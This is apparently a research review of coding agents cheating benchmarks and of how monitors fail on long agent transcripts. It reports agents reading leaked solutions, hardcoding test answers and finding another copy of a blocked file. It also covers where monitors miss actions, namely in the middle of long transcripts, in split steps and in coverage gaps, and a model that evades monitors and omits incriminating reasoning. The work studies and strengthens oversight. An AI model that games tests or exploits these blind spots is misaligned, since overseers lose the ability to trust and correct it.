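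These are deliberate attacks, and in most of them the attacker could see part of the official fix. To find out what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for another coding model. About 19% gave a different answer from the official fix on a case the task described. Many of the differences were harmless. Two model reviewers agreed that 6% of the patches were wrong, and at least one of them judged 11% to be wrong. One wrong patch looks like an exploit, because it recognized the random numbers used in the tests and returned stored answers. Another, which doesn't look like an exploit, passed while loading only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load.

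On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan found attacks for 9 of 112 tasks but confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from five leading models. That count is a strict lower bound. Rajan also cites another audit, which used different models and looser rules for what counts as wrong, and which rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The share of wrong programs that tests let through is therefore very uncertain.

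Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs for deliberate cheating. They required evidence of a specific trick, of the agent's knowing choice to use it, and of its relevance to the grade. A run that passed only because the checks were weak did not count. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating changed a great deal between generations of models:

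| Company | Earlier model | Middle model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of this cheating consisted of finding the official solution in the project's stored history, which is a leaked answer rather than a gap in the tests. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent drop in cheating to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to that history or to the internet. The later models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

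Closing one route to the answer sometimes left another open. On one task, the researchers blocked the command that an agent had used to read a protected file. Repeating the command then failed, but in one of seven new attempts, the agent found another copy of the file elsewhere on the system. The researchers removed that copy too, and the agent did not reach the file in any of four further attempts. This is a single task, but it shows why developers should test a fix with new runs as well as by repeating the original exploit.

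Agents may also search for a leaked solution when there is none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult repair tasks after removing the solutions from the project history and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the solution in places such as deleted versions of the code, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments that leaked solutions. But the paper's count of searches includes actions such as listing installed libraries, which can be a normal part of debugging.

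Agents that cheat less can still write bad programs, and recent models still score much lower on held-out cases than on visible ones. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent could test its work on two visible cases, and six held-out cases covered more of the written requirements. Work that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones.

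Selecting runs with high visible scores exaggerates the drop on held-out cases, because some of those runs were lucky on two cases. But even the strongest builders averaged only 19.1 on the held-out cases across all ten tasks. Some of the agents they delivered had code that looked complete but did no work when it ran. Giving the builders more visible cases, telling them to test their work, or allowing more time per case changed the scores, but the held-out results stayed low. This suggests that the builders failed more from inability than from a shortage of visible tests.

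## Monitors on long agent transcripts: what they miss and what laboratories cover

A test suite checks the finished program. A monitor has to read the transcript to find out how an agent produced the program and what else the agent did. A coding agent's transcript often exceeds 500,000 tokens. Long runs also give an agent more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

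### Fitting a long run into a monitor

Suppose the payroll agent now works for two days and takes 4,000 steps. At step 800 it copies the real salary list into a folder of test data, and at step 3,700 it sends that folder to an outside contractor. Copying data for a test is routine, and so is sending test data to a contractor, but together the two steps give the contractor everyone's salary.

If a transcript has 4,000 steps and the monitor can process only 400 at once, the company can truncate the transcript, split it, summarize it or sample from it. A monitor with a larger limit could read the whole transcript.

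| Method | What the monitor receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | the last 400 steps | the copying at step 800 |
| Splitting | ten pieces of 400 steps, one at a time | the link between the two steps |
| Summarizing | a short account of the run | anything the summary omits, such as that the salaries were real |
| Sampling | 400 steps drawn at random | at least one of the two steps in 99% of cases |
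| Reading everything | all 4,000 steps | no text, but it may overlook some |

When a transcript is split, the monitor reads every step, but no single piece contains grounds for an alarm. Overlapping the pieces helps only if the two steps are close enough to fall into the same piece. Splitting also adds false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless ten-piece runs. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real cases.

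Sampling whole runs works better here than sampling individual steps. A monitor that reads a tenth of the steps in every run receives both halves of the pair 1% of the time, while one that reads a tenth of the runs in full receives both 10% of the time.

A summary could include both steps, but its writer would have to know at step 800 what will matter at step 3,700. "Prepared test data" is a reasonable description of the copying, but it omits the crucial fact. One remedy is to keep a running record of particular facts, such as which folders contain personal data, and check later steps against it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a harmful task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes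 did much better, and using it in a group of monitors cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage monitor that keeps a ledger, to break one large judgment into smaller ones.

### Detection by length and position

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Sam Martin and Fabien Roger tested monitors that read the entire transcript. They added dangerous actions to real, harmless Claude Code sessions in two ways. In the easier test, they attached an obviously malicious command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address, to one of the agent's tool calls. In the harder test, they joined the sessions to transcripts from the MonitorBench collection in which an agent disables a firewall. The dangerous part was the same at every transcript length, so differences in detection came from the text around it.

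The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to automatically review its own agents' transcripts. Each monitor had to answer yes or no. A monitor can catch every dangerous action by flagging every transcript, so the researchers adjusted the instructions until each model flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. They did not measure the false-alarm rate more precisely, so comparisons between transcript lengths for one model are more reliable than comparisons between models.

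The monitors missed the dangerous actions in MonitorBench transcripts 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the transcripts. Even obvious dangerous commands became much harder to detect in the middle of a long session, and no monitor caught all of them.

Monitors did worst when the MonitorBench transcript was in the middle of the input. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. Longer inputs make language models less reliable at other tasks too. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found this even when models only had to copy a series of repeated words.

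More reasoning usually helped Martin and Roger's monitors, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when the harmless activity came before the MonitorBench transcripts, and Opus 4.6 did not use its larger reasoning allowance. After every tool call, the researchers also inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions. This improved detection of the obvious commands, but not of the subtler actions when they had 300,000 tokens on each side.

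Another partial remedy is to run the monitor repeatedly while the agent works. Each time, the monitor reads everything up to the latest action, so a dangerous action is near the end of the text at least once. The monitor caught more of the dangerous actions when it ran more often. But each reading starts again from the beginning, which greatly increases the amount of processing. For the 4,000-step payroll run, reading every 400 steps means processing 22,000 steps, 5.5 times as many as a single reading at the end. Reading after every step means processing about 8 million, or 2,000 times as many, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. Martin and Roger therefore also tested running the monitor after only some of the actions, and they cite Anthropic's sabotage risk report for this arrangement.

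Repeated reading helps more with the problem of position than with that of length. In the test that put 800,000 tokens before the dangerous transcript, the transcript was already at the end, but the monitors still missed more than they did without the extra text.

Training a monitor for the task has not solved the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older model, on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens that contained artificial one-line attacks. The model got much better at finding very similar attacks but showed no statistically significant improvement on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts. Training it on an unrelated task, checking artificial business logs against a written policy, helped it slightly with the obvious commands but made it worse on MonitorBench.

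Length can also make monitors too suspicious. Yang and colleagues artificially lengthened runs of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. Raising the alarm threshold would not help much, because it would tend to clear the malicious runs first. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different kinds of verdict. They show that the number of alarms alone is a poor measure of how well a monitor handles long transcripts.

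In Martin and Roger's experiments, every dangerous action took up only a short part of the transcript. They expect actions spread over a whole session, like the two payroll steps, to be even harder to detect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes runs that split the harm across steps. Monitors that followed the agent's actions step by step could tell harmful runs from harmless ones, but they raised their first alarm during the harmful part in only 33% to 50% of the harmful runs. In the rest, they either raised no alarm or raised the first one elsewhere, which would have misdirected a reviewer who started there. They also flagged runs in which the agent had refused a harmful request. These transcripts were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to real sessions.

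### When the transcript does not contain the answer

Other failures occur at any transcript length. Xu tested monitors for an AI service whose customers share one system. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The answer is a leak if the address belongs to another customer, but the transcript contains only the question and the answer. In the basic version of the test, Xu drew both customers' details at random from the same four plausible values, so leaked answers look the same as correct ones.

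Xu scored monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of correct answers they approve. Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that reads a single transcript, the highest possible balanced accuracy is

½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different the transcripts of leaks and correct answers are. It is 0 if every transcript is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. Suppose 40% of leaks state the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group instead of an address, while the rest look like correct answers. TV is then 0.4, and the best possible monitor reaches 70% by blocking the obvious leaks and approving everything else.

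In the basic version, TV is 0, so by the formula, any model's expected score is 50%. The language models Xu used averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Most of them are old by now, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, but a better model could not beat 50%.

Monitors also failed to use information that was in the transcript. When every leak stated the wrong kind of value, a 20-line program could detect them all, but nine language models averaged only 61%. Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. This raised their average from 59% to 84%, so much of the problem was that the models did not make this check without being told to.

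If the transcript doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether an answer leaked another customer's data, the company can get it by running the same request again with different data in that customer's account. A correct answer stays the same, while a leaked one usually changes. On short sessions, monitors averaged 90% when they were given both runs and told to compare the stated values. They stayed at 50% when they had to imagine the second run.

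Across the two runs, five of the seven monitors did as well or better at 64 turns than at 2, but the other two lost up to 39 points. Those two were almost perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. Averaging all seven would have shown a gentle decline, which no single monitor had. A company would have to test its own monitor at the session lengths it expects in use.

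With a second run, the company must also choose which parts of the response to compare. When monitors compared only the detail the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in a remark elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90% of the leaks in such remarks but also flagged 76% of harmless responses, because the assistant words its answers differently each time. So the comparison is also a partial-coverage monitor, unless the company can tolerate a very large number of false alarms.

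Xu gives other examples of properties that cannot be determined from a single transcript. One is whether a model behaves differently when it believes somebody is watching, which the experiments did not test. Relocation also cannot be determined from one transcript, because detecting it requires comparing the same agent under different monitor coverage.

### Coverage at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test two separate claims. The first is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, and the second is that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred.

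OpenAI has published figures mainly on the first claim. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. That summer, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The July figures in the table below are these two testers' estimates of coverage, taken from *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

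The later rows come from two OpenAI documents. *Safety overview* (2026) covers the September release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system as of October.

| Date | Activity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | internal coding agents | over 99.9% |
| July 2026 | internal Codex agents | 99.2% eligible |
| July 2026 | all agent traffic from the strongest models | 75% to 94% eligible |
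| July 2026 | reinforcement learning runs | none |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra inside the company | full transcripts, with chain of thought |
| September 2026 | outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools | all |
| October 2026 | reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | all |

In July, the figures for coding agents would have been misleading about agent traffic as a whole, since up to a quarter of the strongest models' agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring. Constantin reports that the monitor also skipped about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from May to July because of a fault that affected long sessions, which OpenAI fixed during the outside review. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible throughout that period, the monitor covered about 89%.

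Coverage of internal work matters because failures can occur where a company's safeguards do not run. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the events as unsafe. If so, those guardrails were not in place where the events occurred.

Reviews can also come late. Ellis reports that in March OpenAI's monitor reviewed an agent's work within 30 minutes of completion. That is quick for a ten-minute task, but in the payroll agent's two-day run, a review at the end would come more than a day and a half after the copying at step 800, if the steps are evenly spaced. Reading the transcript repeatedly during the run would shorten the delay and catch more of what happens in the middle.

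OpenAI's current system starts with probes, followed by a language model that reviews the agent's behavior, an investigative agent, and further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. If each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, later layers can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first one missed. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The traffic audits could serve as an independent check if OpenAI does not use them for training or model selection.

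The share of misbehavior that the monitors miss in real traffic is much less certain than the share of traffic they cover. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet measure the missed share confidently without more targeted tests. Covering 99.9% of transcripts would do little to catch misbehavior in the middle of long ones if the monitor detected only 5% of it, as in Martin and Roger's worst result. OpenAI's reviewer may well do better, since it runs with more reasoning, but coverage figures don't measure how much misbehavior it catches.

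Anthropic also uses language models to review its agents' transcripts. A METR researcher spent three weeks stress-testing part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched (METR, 2026). METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which describes many of these systems. This general judgment is useful, but it is not an estimate of how many runs or actions the monitors cover.

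### Comparing monitored and unmonitored runs

The experiments on long transcripts cannot show that behavior moves to the parts that monitors miss, because Martin and Roger inserted the dangerous actions themselves and a program generated the leaks Xu studied. Similarly, the coverage figures show where OpenAI's monitor did not check, but not what the agents did there.

Flag counts from monitored runs are hard to interpret because a lower count could mean better behavior, less visible misbehavior or some of each. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to mention incriminating facts in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers deliberately push it to. OpenAI's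 other alignment tests support the explanation that Astra behaves better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists fixed tests and adversarial audits alongside monitoring.

No published observational study appears to compare how often the same agents misbehave in monitored and unmonitored runs. If OpenAI kept transcripts of the traffic its monitor skipped, reviewers could apply the same careful procedure to a random sample of them and a sample of monitored traffic. This review would serve the same purpose as the satellite in Zou's study of air pollution. But the two groups probably contain different kinds of work, so monitoring might not be the cause of any difference in misbehavior. The expansion of coverage to reinforcement learning runs allows a before-and-after comparison, though OpenAI also changed its models and other safeguards in the same months. Randomly choosing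 which low-risk runs to monitor would better isolate the effect of monitoring. Even then, the monitor could change the agents' behavior only if its verdicts affected them or they knew about it.

Researchers could also check whether unwanted actions shift toward the middle of transcripts, where detection is weakest, once the monitor's verdicts begin to have consequences. They would have to compare rates per step, because the middle makes up most of a long transcript. If the first and last 100,000 tokens of a million-token session count as its ends, an agent that spread its unwanted actions evenly would still take 80% of them in the middle.
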